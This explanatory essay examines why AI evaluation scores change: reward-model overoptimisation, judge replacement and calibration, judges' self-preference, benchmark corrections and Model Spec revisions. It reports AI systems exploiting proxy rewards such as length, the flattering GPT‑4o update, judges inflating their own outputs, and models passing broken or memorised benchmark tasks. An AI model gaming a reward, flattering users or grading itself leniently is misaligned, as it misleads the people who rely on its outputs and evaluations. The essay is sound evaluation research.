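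The simplest way to optimise for a score is best-of-*n* selection. The language model generates *n* responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger *n* optimises more strongly for the score.

To compare amounts of pressure, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities of the possible responses have moved from the original ones. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response *y* and π(y) is the probability after optimisation, then

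KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a response used to appear once in a hundred tries and now appears every time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-*n*, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from about 1.4 for 10 responses to about 5.9 for 1,000.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality under best-of-*n* selection followed

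quality = d(a − bd)

where quality starts at zero, *a* describes how fast it rises at first and *b* how strongly it bends back down. The peak is at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula gives these values.

| Distance *d* | Responses to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |

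Quality peaks at a distance of 5 and returns to its starting level at 10, but the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress. These values of *a* and *b* are illustrative. Reaching the peak would require generating 200 billion responses to each prompt, which nobody could do. Gao and colleagues selected from at most 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. If *b* is larger, as it tends to be when the reward model is smaller, quality peaks at a distance developers can reach.

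For true quality to fall while the proxy rises, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about extreme responses. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that more detail is better, and then give its top score to a reply far longer than any that people compared. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy is true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, about half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the proxy exaggerates progress but true quality still rises.

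Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in reinforcement learning, though a slightly different formula describes it. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping the training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is only one of the features a model can exploit.

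*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the newest work, examines how much more preference data would help. The researchers again used a large reward model in place of people, and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true quality they could reach grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. In the law's simplest form, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 40 per cent, and doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 takes a trillion. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as they collect more comparisons, and that the extra distance should grow with the logarithm of that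 number. They haven't tested the law with human preferences or with the kind of training that changes a model's weights.

All these experiments use a stand-in for "true quality". In the two that used a large reward model, the stand-in represents the raters' preferences, so the fall shows that the proxy diverged from those preferences, not that the raters preferred responses that were bad for them. The April 2025 update does seem to have involved raters preferring such responses, because the trial users who rated the new GPT‑4o liked it. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would have made predictions of their preferences more accurate, including their preference for flattery.

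### Where approval is good evidence

Developers still have good reasons to collect preferences. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can also report faults that no one thought to test for. Their complaints led Anthropic to identify a problem with a word limit in Claude Code that had passed weeks of internal testing. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise its mistake with GPT‑4o within days of the launch. The A/B test had missed the mistake, perhaps because the test included fewer users or combined their reactions into totals.

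People's approval is also some evidence that a response is correct. In Wen's programming task, raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program worked and 0.63 with other raters' verdicts. When Chandna and colleagues gave their models the full passage, the trained model's accuracy rose by 23 points, even though its reward came from a model of general human preferences. Training on preferences can make a model more accurate if the person or model judging the responses can see the evidence.

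For some qualities, people's preferences are the best measure available. If people find a tone cold or a joke annoying, no expert can show that they are mistaken. Clarity is a little different, because readers know when a reply confuses them but not when they have misunderstood it. A tester can ask them which reply was clearer and also check their understanding with a question about what they read.

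A vote is most useful when the replies differ only in ways that voters can judge. If two replies give the same facts with the same caveats and one is warmer, a vote among the people who will read them is probably the best evidence available. If the warmer reply also drops a caveat, choosing between them requires judging whether the caveat was needed, which many users can't do. Even when the vote is fair, a 60 per cent majority for the warmer reply leaves two users in five with the one they like less. OpenAI proposed letting people choose from several default personalities because no single one can suit everybody.

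## When the automated judge is replaced

People can't vote on every response, so developers leave much of the scoring to automated judges. They often replace a judge when a newer model comes out, and the scores can then change even if every response stays the same.

### How a judge arrives at a score

An evaluator sends the judge a prompt containing the question, the response and instructions for scoring. Depending on the instructions, the judge gives a number, chooses between two responses, or answers yes or no for each item in a rubric. Its reply often includes reasons, and ordinary software extracts the score.

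The judge's prompt can't fully specify what a score means. It might define 7 out of 10 as "good, with minor flaws", but the judge's weights determine which flaws it finds and which of them it counts as minor. A new judge given the same prompt can find different flaws or count different ones as minor.

The order in which a judge sees two responses can also affect its verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) showed judges pairs of responses in both orders. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study, changed its verdict on 32 per cent of pairs when the order changed. Four larger MiniMax models did so on 12 to 15 per cent. Replacing a judge can therefore change how much order affects the verdicts, as well as the standard applied.

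### Three kinds of change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* distinguishes three ways in which a new judge can differ from the old one: a moved origin, a changed order and a loss of resolution. Suppose the old judge gives accuracy 70 per cent of the weight and clarity 30 per cent. The last three columns show how three different replacements might score the same responses. (The numbers are invented.)

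| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7 |

When the scale's origin moves, every score rises by 1 point and the ranking stays the same. If the developer accepts responses that score at least 7, two pass under the new judge, while none passed under the old one. To correct this, the developer calibrates the new judge by having both judges score some of the same responses, working out the conversion (here, subtract 1) and applying it to the new judge's other scores.

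The judge in the next column gives accuracy only 40 per cent of the weight, so B overtakes A. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score can't correct for the change of judge, because A lost 1.2 points and B gained 1.2. The developer has to rescore all the old responses with the new judge or keep the old judge.

The last judge gives every response a 7, so its scores contain no information about which response is better. The average rises from about 5.8 to 7, as it would with a lenient judge, but calibration would only turn every 7 into a 5.8. The developer should not use this judge.

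### Five real replacements

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested judge replacements on 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals and identified their weaknesses. The main experiment compared old and new versions of three open models, whose weights the researchers could hold fixed. They later added two pairs of commercial models. Each pair scored the proposals with the same instructions.

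The researchers reserved 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 with clear flaws and 12 without. The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores vary.

| Old and new judge | Change on the anchors | Change on other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
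| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT‑5.4 → GPT‑5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | Not tested |

Newer judges were therefore not consistently harsher. Qwen came closest to a uniform shift in scores, but its ranking of the proposals also changed. Of the proposals in the old version's top 30 per cent, 37 per cent dropped out under the new version. Much of this was noise, since 24 to 29 per cent dropped out between two runs of the same version. A conversion fitted to the scores could correct most of the average shift, but it removed less than 8 per cent of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. Such a conversion could make two systems' average scores comparable and still give many individual responses the wrong score.

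Gemma's average change on the other proposals was small enough to be chance. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It also ranked the proposals differently. The two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.51, compared with at least 0.70 between two runs of the same version. Using more of the scale could explain the differences in strictness, but not the change in order.

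The new Mistral judge gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, and 59 per cent of the top 30 per cent changed. Two random selections would differ by 70 per cent. The old Mistral was already erratic, with 38 per cent of its top group changing between runs. The study attributes only about 14 points of turnover to the new version, but that analysis implies a total of about 34 per cent, not 59. The difference may come from ties, because the tie-breaking rule largely determines which proposals reach the top when so many scores are equal. The identical scores are much clearer evidence than the turnover that the judge had stopped working.

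Yet the new Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, its lists separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old version's did. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread in its scores, and the spread didn't collapse when it judged computer code. The problem depended on the combination of model, prompt and task, so a developer who had tested the judge only on code would have missed it.

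The two versions of a judge might also differ because one knows more about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. This makes knowledge a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the facts covered only about 5 per cent of the weaknesses that reviewers had found.

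The researchers propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on the anchors before relying on a new judge. They first check for a loss of resolution, which they diagnose if more than half the scores are identical or the judge barely separates clean proposals from flawed ones. They then check whether the old and new judges' rankings differ more than rankings from two runs of the same version. If they don't, but more than 10 per cent of accept-or-reject decisions change, the researchers recommend calibration.

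The audit is useful for catching a collapse like Mistral's, but less reliable for choosing between the other two remedies. Taken literally, the ranking check would flag every pair with reported repeat runs, including the two GPT models, for which the study recommends calibration. The anchors can also understate the size of a shift. GPT‑5.5 changed 12.5 per cent of decisions on the anchors but 33 per cent on the other proposals, and calibration reduced the 33 per cent only to 19. The researchers settled the thresholds after seeing most of the open-model results, so only the two commercial pairs test them independently.

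### Essays and choices between responses

The same problem appears in essay marking, where two examiners can rank essays similarly but differ in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had 12 models score 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest judge scored the essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. All five judge replacements changed the average score by more than chance would explain.

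| Old and new judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

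Agreement with human scores rose clearly in two cases, fell in two and showed no clear change for Llama. Sunkavalli had predicted that strictness would change but agreement would not. The agreement statistic in the last column falls when a judge is too strict or too lenient, whereas correlation stays the same if a judge scores every essay higher or lower by the same amount. Since the correlations hardly moved, most of the changes in agreement probably came from changes in the judges' strictness. Sonnet 4.6 agreed less with the human scores than Sonnet 4.5 did, but ranked the essays at least as well.

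A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would have seen marks fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Calibration on 100 essays with human scores removed almost all of this false decline, but it helped individual students much less. With a pass mark of 600 and the human scores as the standard, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays. Calibration cut this to 10 per cent but raised wrongful passes from 1 to 16 per cent.

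The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, so they are not a perfect standard. Sunkavalli used models hosted by Amazon, so some of the shifts could come from Amazon's serving software rather than new weights. During the study, Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli's account, so an evaluator who plans to keep the old judge may lose access to it.

Yang and colleagues tested whether newer or larger judges more often choose the response that humans judged better of two. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 per cent on a set of deliberately difficult comparisons. No further step up in size brought a statistically clear gain, and neither did any move from one MiniMax release to the next. No judge ranked first on all four of the study's datasets.

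Two judges that are each right on about 85 per cent of comparisons can still disagree on as many as 30 per cent if they make their mistakes on different comparisons. The MiniMax results therefore don't show that one release could replace another without changing which system wins.

All three studies found that a newer version number is a poor guide to how a judge will behave, and that its behaviour on one task may not carry over to another. The proposal and essay studies also found that calibration corrects averages much better than individual scores. This limitation matters less for a developer comparing the average quality of two chatbots than for one using a judge to approve each response.

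### A result that disappeared in June

An evaluator may not know that the judge has changed. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) tested how a judge's preferences shape another system, using OpenAI's dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the judge. The other system chose among 11 prompting styles, such as working step by step or reasoning from first principles. GPT-4o compared that system's responses with a baseline, and the software then made the winning styles more likely to be chosen. Liu measured how strongly practice on one kind of task affected the mix of styles the system ended up with on another.

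In May 2026 the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs, and anything above 0.5 counts as strong. In June, under the same model name, it was zero in each of eight runs. Liu says an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation.

The evidence doesn't rule out a fault elsewhere. Liu reached the model through a third-party service, which could have sent the requests to a different model or returned errors. A result of exactly zero in every run also looks more like a fault than a change of preference. The software chose styles at random, so even a judge with no preferences should have produced small differences between runs. If the software had received no usable verdicts and never adjusted the styles, the result would have been exactly zero.

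On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through another service, and the strong effect returned. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, either it had reversed the change by then or the second service offered a different version. The paper describes this run as a successful test through OpenAI's official interface, but elsewhere says nobody tried one. The raw replies from May and June could partly settle why the results differed, since error messages in place of verdicts would point to the software.

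### When a system judges its own answers

A developer may also use the updated system, or a closely related one, as the new judge. This adds the problem of self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own responses higher than they deserve. A high win rate for a judge's own responses doesn't prove self-preference, because those responses may be better.

To separate the two, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

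self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

The answer is the same in both terms, so a model gets no credit for writing well. A positive result means the model placed its own answer closer to first than the other models did. All eight models did so, by 1.22 places on average.

GPT‑5.6 Sol showed the largest self-preference, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of competitors, but the other judges also ranked them highly, at about 2.0. Its self-preference of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible, since no answer can rank higher than first. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 19 per cent of competitors, but still placed them 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

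Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the other judges' average is only a stand-in for quality. In an individual case, a model could be right about its own answer and the other seven wrong, but that explanation is less convincing when all eight models favour themselves.

Hiding the names evidently doesn't prevent the effect, and showing them reduced it slightly. Models may instead favour text that resembles what they would write. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of older open models, without letting any judge score its own responses. Judges still gave their own family's responses 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Human verdicts on a subset of the responses didn't explain the difference. The judges also predicted their own family's text more easily, giving each token about twice the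 probability on average. Allowing for this familiarity reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when models judged selections instead of written text and weren't told whose they were. That fits the familiarity explanation, because a selection carries little writing style. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. Since labels raised self-preference in this experiment but slightly lowered it in the medical one, neither result can be assumed to hold for other tasks.

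An automated judge can favour its own work even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check. GPT‑5 was right 97 per cent of the time. But it was about 20 times as likely to say that a failing program would pass if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had. The overall accuracy figure hid this bias because GPT‑5 had written only one of the 12 sets of programs.

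Some of this may be repeated error rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstood a problem while writing the program can misunderstand it again while judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats wrong answers from an equally capable model. Otherwise they may mistake ordinary errors on hard questions for self-preference. The cause affects how to fix the judge, but in both cases the judge passes faults that an independent one might catch.

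GPT‑6 Luna's HealthBench score fell by 2.2 points in October. On the same benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT‑5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. An error of that size could make a real loss look like a gain. Using a panel drawn from several model families reduced this self-preference in their tests but didn't eliminate it.

None of these results shows how strongly a new version favours its own answers over those of the version it replaced. The two versions are closely related, so the new one may also favour the old one's answers, which would cancel out some of the preference. Ansari and colleagues found a family effect of 1.27 places, about the same as the effect for a model's own answers, but their family average includes the model's own answers, so it can't separate the two effects.

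If a new model picks its own answers over the old model's in 56 per cent of comparisons, that is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence is stronger if the old model also picks the new answers, because self-preference should bias it towards its own. For the same reason, if the new model picks the old answers, that is stronger evidence that the old answers are better. Self-judging can also help find faults, because a person can check any error the model flags in its own answer. If the model flags no errors, that is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

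### When the newer judge is more accurate

Developers can reasonably reply that a new judge gives different scores because the old scores were wrong. Results for two of the open judges in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* support this. On the anchors, the gap between clean and flawed proposals grew from 1.9 to 3.2 standard deviations for Qwen and from 1.0 to 3.9 for Gemma. The new Gemma's scores correlated at 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open judges. Gemma's new ranking was very different from its old one and probably better.

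To show that a new judge is more accurate, an evaluator needs a standard that neither judge influenced, such as programs that can be run or verdicts from experts who have checked the facts. Both judges should score the same responses, drawn from the task the developer cares about. Human verdicts can be too noisy to show reliably which of two good judges is better. On one dataset used by Yang and colleagues, the best judge agreed with the human verdicts slightly more than people agreed with one another.

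The evaluator also has to measure each judge's accuracy separately on the old and new systems' responses. Suppose both systems are wrong 20 per cent of the time and both judges approve every correct response. The old judge approves 30 per cent of wrong responses from either system. The new judge approves 10 per cent of the old system's wrong responses but 40 per cent of the new system's, perhaps because it is closely related to the new system.

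| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the old system | 86% | 82% |
| Approval of the new system | 86% | 88% |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 94% | 95% |

Although the new judge is more accurate overall, its scores show a 6-point improvement that didn't happen. The old judge's scores correctly show no difference because its mistakes, though more frequent, affect both systems' scores equally.

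Even if the new judge is more accurate on both systems' responses, the evaluator has to rescore the old system's saved responses with it before claiming that the new system is better.

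## When the written standard or the test is revised

Scores can also change even when the judge stays the same, because someone has revised the test or the written standard. Whether the new scores are better evidence than the old ones depends on the reason for the revision.

### Correction, clarification and new target

A *correction* fixes a standard or test that failed to measure what its makers intended, such as a maths test with a wrong answer in its key. A *clarification* settles a question that the old wording left open. If a rubric asks for "a short reply" and a later version sets a limit of 100 words, a 120-word reply that was arguable before now fails. A *new target* changes the aim, for example when a rubric that rewarded completeness starts to reward brevity.

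A revision can correct the old measure, clarify it, or change its target. The difference depends on what the people who wrote the old measure would say about a disputed response. If they would call the old score a mistake, the revision is a correction. If they would say their text didn't settle the matter, it is a clarification. If they would stand by the old score, the target has changed. Developers have a reason to present a new target as a correction, because a correction would mean their unflattering old scores were wrong. If the target has changed, those scores still measure performance on the old target.

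### Three corrected or discredited tests

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of original maths problems that take specialists hours or days. A model submits its answer as code, and software checks it. A second review of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, but by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI released a second version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

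Scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed similar, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports. Simple arithmetic shows why the two can go together. Suppose errors make a share *e* of the problems impossible to get marked right, and they fall equally on easy and hard problems. A model that can solve a share *q* of sound problems then scores

q(1 − e)

When *e* is 40 per cent, a model that can solve 80 per cent of sound problems scores 48, and one that can solve 50 per cent scores 30. Correcting the errors adds 32 points to the first score and 20 to the second. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them grows from 18 points to 30.

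In the earlier example with four scores, the new responses also gained more than the old ones from the new measure, because it gave more weight to brevity. Here the better model gains more because its correct answers are no longer marked wrong. The four scores alone therefore can't show whether a revision corrected the test or changed what it measures.

Epoch re-scored only some older models. It announced that it had added scores for "a selection of notable models", according to Backlist's repost, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The other older models have only their old scores, which Epoch keeps online on a separate page.

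Comparing scores from the two versions can mislead. At the launch of GPT‑5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 35.4 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, or 17 of its 48 private problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, gives the same model 72.5 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, citing a secondary leaderboard, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. Epoch corrected 12 of the private Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 41. Even if GPT‑5.5 had failed all 19 of those problems at first and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71 per cent. But it had solved at most 17 of the 29 private problems that Epoch did not change. At that rate it would solve about 7 of the corrected ones and score about 59 per cent. The rest of the rise probably came from different settings or chance.

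An earlier repair shows when a test can be re-scored without running the models again. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. In one, the marking software was wrong, so Epoch re-marked the saved answers. In the other, the question itself was wrong, so the saved answers could not be used. Epoch put the corrected question only to models that had already scored above 10 per cent, so weaker models had no chance to gain credit for it. Each of the 48 problems is worth about 2 percentage points.

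METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had to correct its arithmetic instead of its questions. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in the time a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the model's passes and failures, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve too flat (METR, 2026).

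A model that completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 4 hours if *β* is 1 and about 5.7 hours if *β* is 0.8. For a weaker model that completes 20 per cent, the same flattening of the curve cuts the horizon from 15 minutes to about 11. The mistake therefore widened the gap between weak and strong models and exaggerated progress. Fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR still had a record of every pass and failure, so it could refit the curves without running any model again, and it published the old and corrected results for every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction in a dated log.

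After the mistake was fixed, the estimate still depended on how METR calculated it. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes after the fix, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out tasks whose details are public. In another check, METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A curve that behaves this way conflicts with METR's own aim, but METR treats the curve's shape as one of several reasonable modelling choices, so the distinction between a mistake and a choice is not always clear.

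Some changes to a test are meant to make its results more precise. By January 2026, METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, which narrowed the margins of error for recent models. The old results were less precise, but the revision did not show that they were wrong.

OpenAI audited two programming tests, but neither audit produced corrected scores. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from public software projects. A model edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). One test required a function called get_annotation, but that name did not appear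 in the problem, so the test rejected working fixes that used any other name.

Unfair tests lowered scores, but memorisation raised them. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the problems or their published fixes, and GPT‑5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test. Without re-scored results, nobody can tell whether the gains developers had announced were overstated or understated. The audit also covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it would have missed most of the tests that wrongly pass bad code.

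OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, mostly by unfair tests or missing instructions, but some by tests so lax that incomplete work passes. In its agent-assisted review, OpenAI classed 27.4 per cent as broken, including 4.1 per cent whose main fault was lax tests. A model that failed all the other broken tasks, 23.3 per cent of the total, could have scored at most 76.7 per cent, so the best model must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirements or remembering the original solution. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, again without corrected scores.

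### Revisions of the Model Spec

A maths problem has an answer its writers were trying to record, but most revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec involve a decision about how its models should behave. The table sorts the main revisions of late 2025, as OpenAI summarised them in its release notes. OpenAI doesn't use the table's labels.

| Date in 2025 | Revision | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Rules that nothing can override now rank above system messages, with which they had shared a level | Clarification |
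| 12 September | Models that take actions must stay within an agreed scope and limit irreversible effects | New target |
| 12 September | "Safe completion" replaces the earlier style of refusal | New target |
| 27 October | In some cases, models may treat a tool's output as having authority | Clarification |
| 27 October | Models should support users' ties to the wider world | New target |
| 18 December | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Both |

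Safe completion means giving as much help as is safe instead of simply refusing. For example, a one-line refusal of a question about a dangerous chemical fitted the earlier style better than the new one.

OpenAI describes the December principles as a clarification of how existing rules apply to teenagers, and some of them probably are. But models should now also refuse to take part in violent immersive roleplay with teenagers. If the general rules allowed such roleplay, as they may have for harmless fiction, the principles added a restriction.

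If a developer deletes a rule, compliance can rise without any change in the system's behaviour, because a reply that broke only that rule now breaks none. A higher compliance score after such a revision needs the same scrutiny as one that follows a change of judge.

### Whether the same reply got worse

Suppose a lonely user writes that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than their friends, and the model replies warmly, "I'm always here, I never get tired of listening, and you can tell me anything." On 27 October 2025, the Model Spec gained a separate section on emotional reliance, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or reliance on the assistant. The same reply now complies less well with the spec, but its likely effect on the user has not changed.

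Any further judgment of the reply depends on why OpenAI added the new section. OpenAI may have learned that such replies lead people to withdraw from their friends. In that case the reply was always harmful, and the revision corrects an omission in the old text. If OpenAI was wrong about the effect, the reply may still be a good one, and the new rule discourages something harmless. Or OpenAI may have already known the effects and since decided to put friendships ahead of momentary comfort. Then it changed its goal, and people who value comfort more can still prefer the old reply. The text of a revision doesn't show which of these happened. An experiment could test only how such replies affect people's friendships, and the release notes don't cite one.

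A new rule can make the same response worse if people rely on the rule. When a country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right, keeping left becomes dangerous, although it was safe the day before. The ranking of instructions in the Model Spec is partly like this. Once OpenAI has published which instructions take priority, companies design products around that order, and a model that follows the old order can break those products. The reply to the lonely user doesn't depend on such a convention, so the revision did not change its effect.

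### Criteria that change during grading

People also revise their standards without publishing anything. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs and writes automatic checks for those criteria. Nine professionals who work with such models tried it and graded a sample of outputs so that the tool could pick the checks that matched their grades.

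The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. They added new ones when they met an unexpected kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They conclude that some criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, so people can't write them all down beforehand.

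Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) followed up part of this in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in Large Language Model Evaluation*, which compares the criteria people set before seeing any outputs with those they set afterwards. They recommend involving subject experts from the start. Studies like these can show that criteria drift happens and what it looks like, but nine people are too few to show how common it is or how much it changes an average score.

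Drift that adds a new criterion often looks like clarification or correction. A grader who had never thought about invented references will usually say, on first seeing one, that they were always unacceptable. Reinterpreting an existing criterion is more worrying, because a model's answers can change the standard used to judge them. If a model is consistently long-winded, for example, the grader may come to read "concise" as "not much longer than usual".

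If a grader's standard shifts during grading, the order of the responses affects the comparison. Suppose a grader marks 100 responses from the old system and then 100 from the new one, and starts to notice unsupported claims only halfway through. The new system loses points for a fault that the grader overlooked in the old one. Shuffling the two sets together before grading spreads the shift over both.

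### The sceptical argument

If standards change this easily, a sceptic can argue from three premises that no update makes answers better by a neutral standard.

1. One answer is better than another only relative to some standard.
2. The update came with a new standard that replaced the old one.
3. No third standard has authority over both.

The sceptic concludes that the new answers are better by the new standard and perhaps worse by the old one, and that nothing more can be said about which answers are better.

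The first premise is reasonable for the qualities in this debate, and the third may be true. But the conclusion doesn't follow if the two standards overlap. When GPT‑5.5 Instant solved the algebra problem that GPT‑5.3 Instant got wrong, OpenAI had not revised the rule for checking a square root. Both standards require a true solution, so the new answer is better under either. Someone might reject truth as a standard, but nobody on either side of these disputes does, and a comparison only needs to be neutral between the people who actually disagree.

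Corrections are a problem for the second premise. When Epoch fixed the faulty problems in FrontierMath, it kept the test's original aim, which was to find out which models reach the right answer. Someone loyal to the old test therefore has as much reason to accept the corrected one as its critics do. METR's refit is similar, because METR itself called its old horizons mistaken and didn't need a higher authority to do so.

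Even real changes of target leave most comparisons alone. In the invented example, the old measure gave completeness 75 per cent of the weight and brevity 25, and the new measure split the weight equally. Suppose an update makes responses less complete by *a* points and briefer by *b* points. If completeness has weight *w*, the total score rises when

b/a > w/(1 − w)

The right-hand side is 3 for the old measure and 1 for the new one, so the two measures give opposite results only when the gain in brevity is between one and three times the loss of completeness. Below that range, the update scores worse than the old version on both measures, and above it, the update scores better on both. An update that improves one quality without harming the other also scores better on both. The invented update lost 5 points of completeness and gained 7 of brevity, a ratio of 1.4, so its score falls on the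 old measure and rises on the new one.

For updates like that one, the sceptic is right that neither score can settle which answers are better. People can still give reasons for one weighting over another, for instance by checking whether the shorter replies leave out something readers needed. This evidence may persuade both sides, or they may agree on what is missing and still disagree about how much it matters.

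Agreement between two standards is also limited evidence that the new answers are better. OpenAI wrote both the old and the new Model Spec, so both could miss the same problem. In April 2025, none of the evaluations in OpenAI's launch process tracked sycophancy, so two versions of that process could both have rated the flattering GPT‑4o as an improvement.

### Judging by the old standard, the new one or both

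A developer still has to decide whether to release an update, and in the disputed range the choice of standard decides the result.

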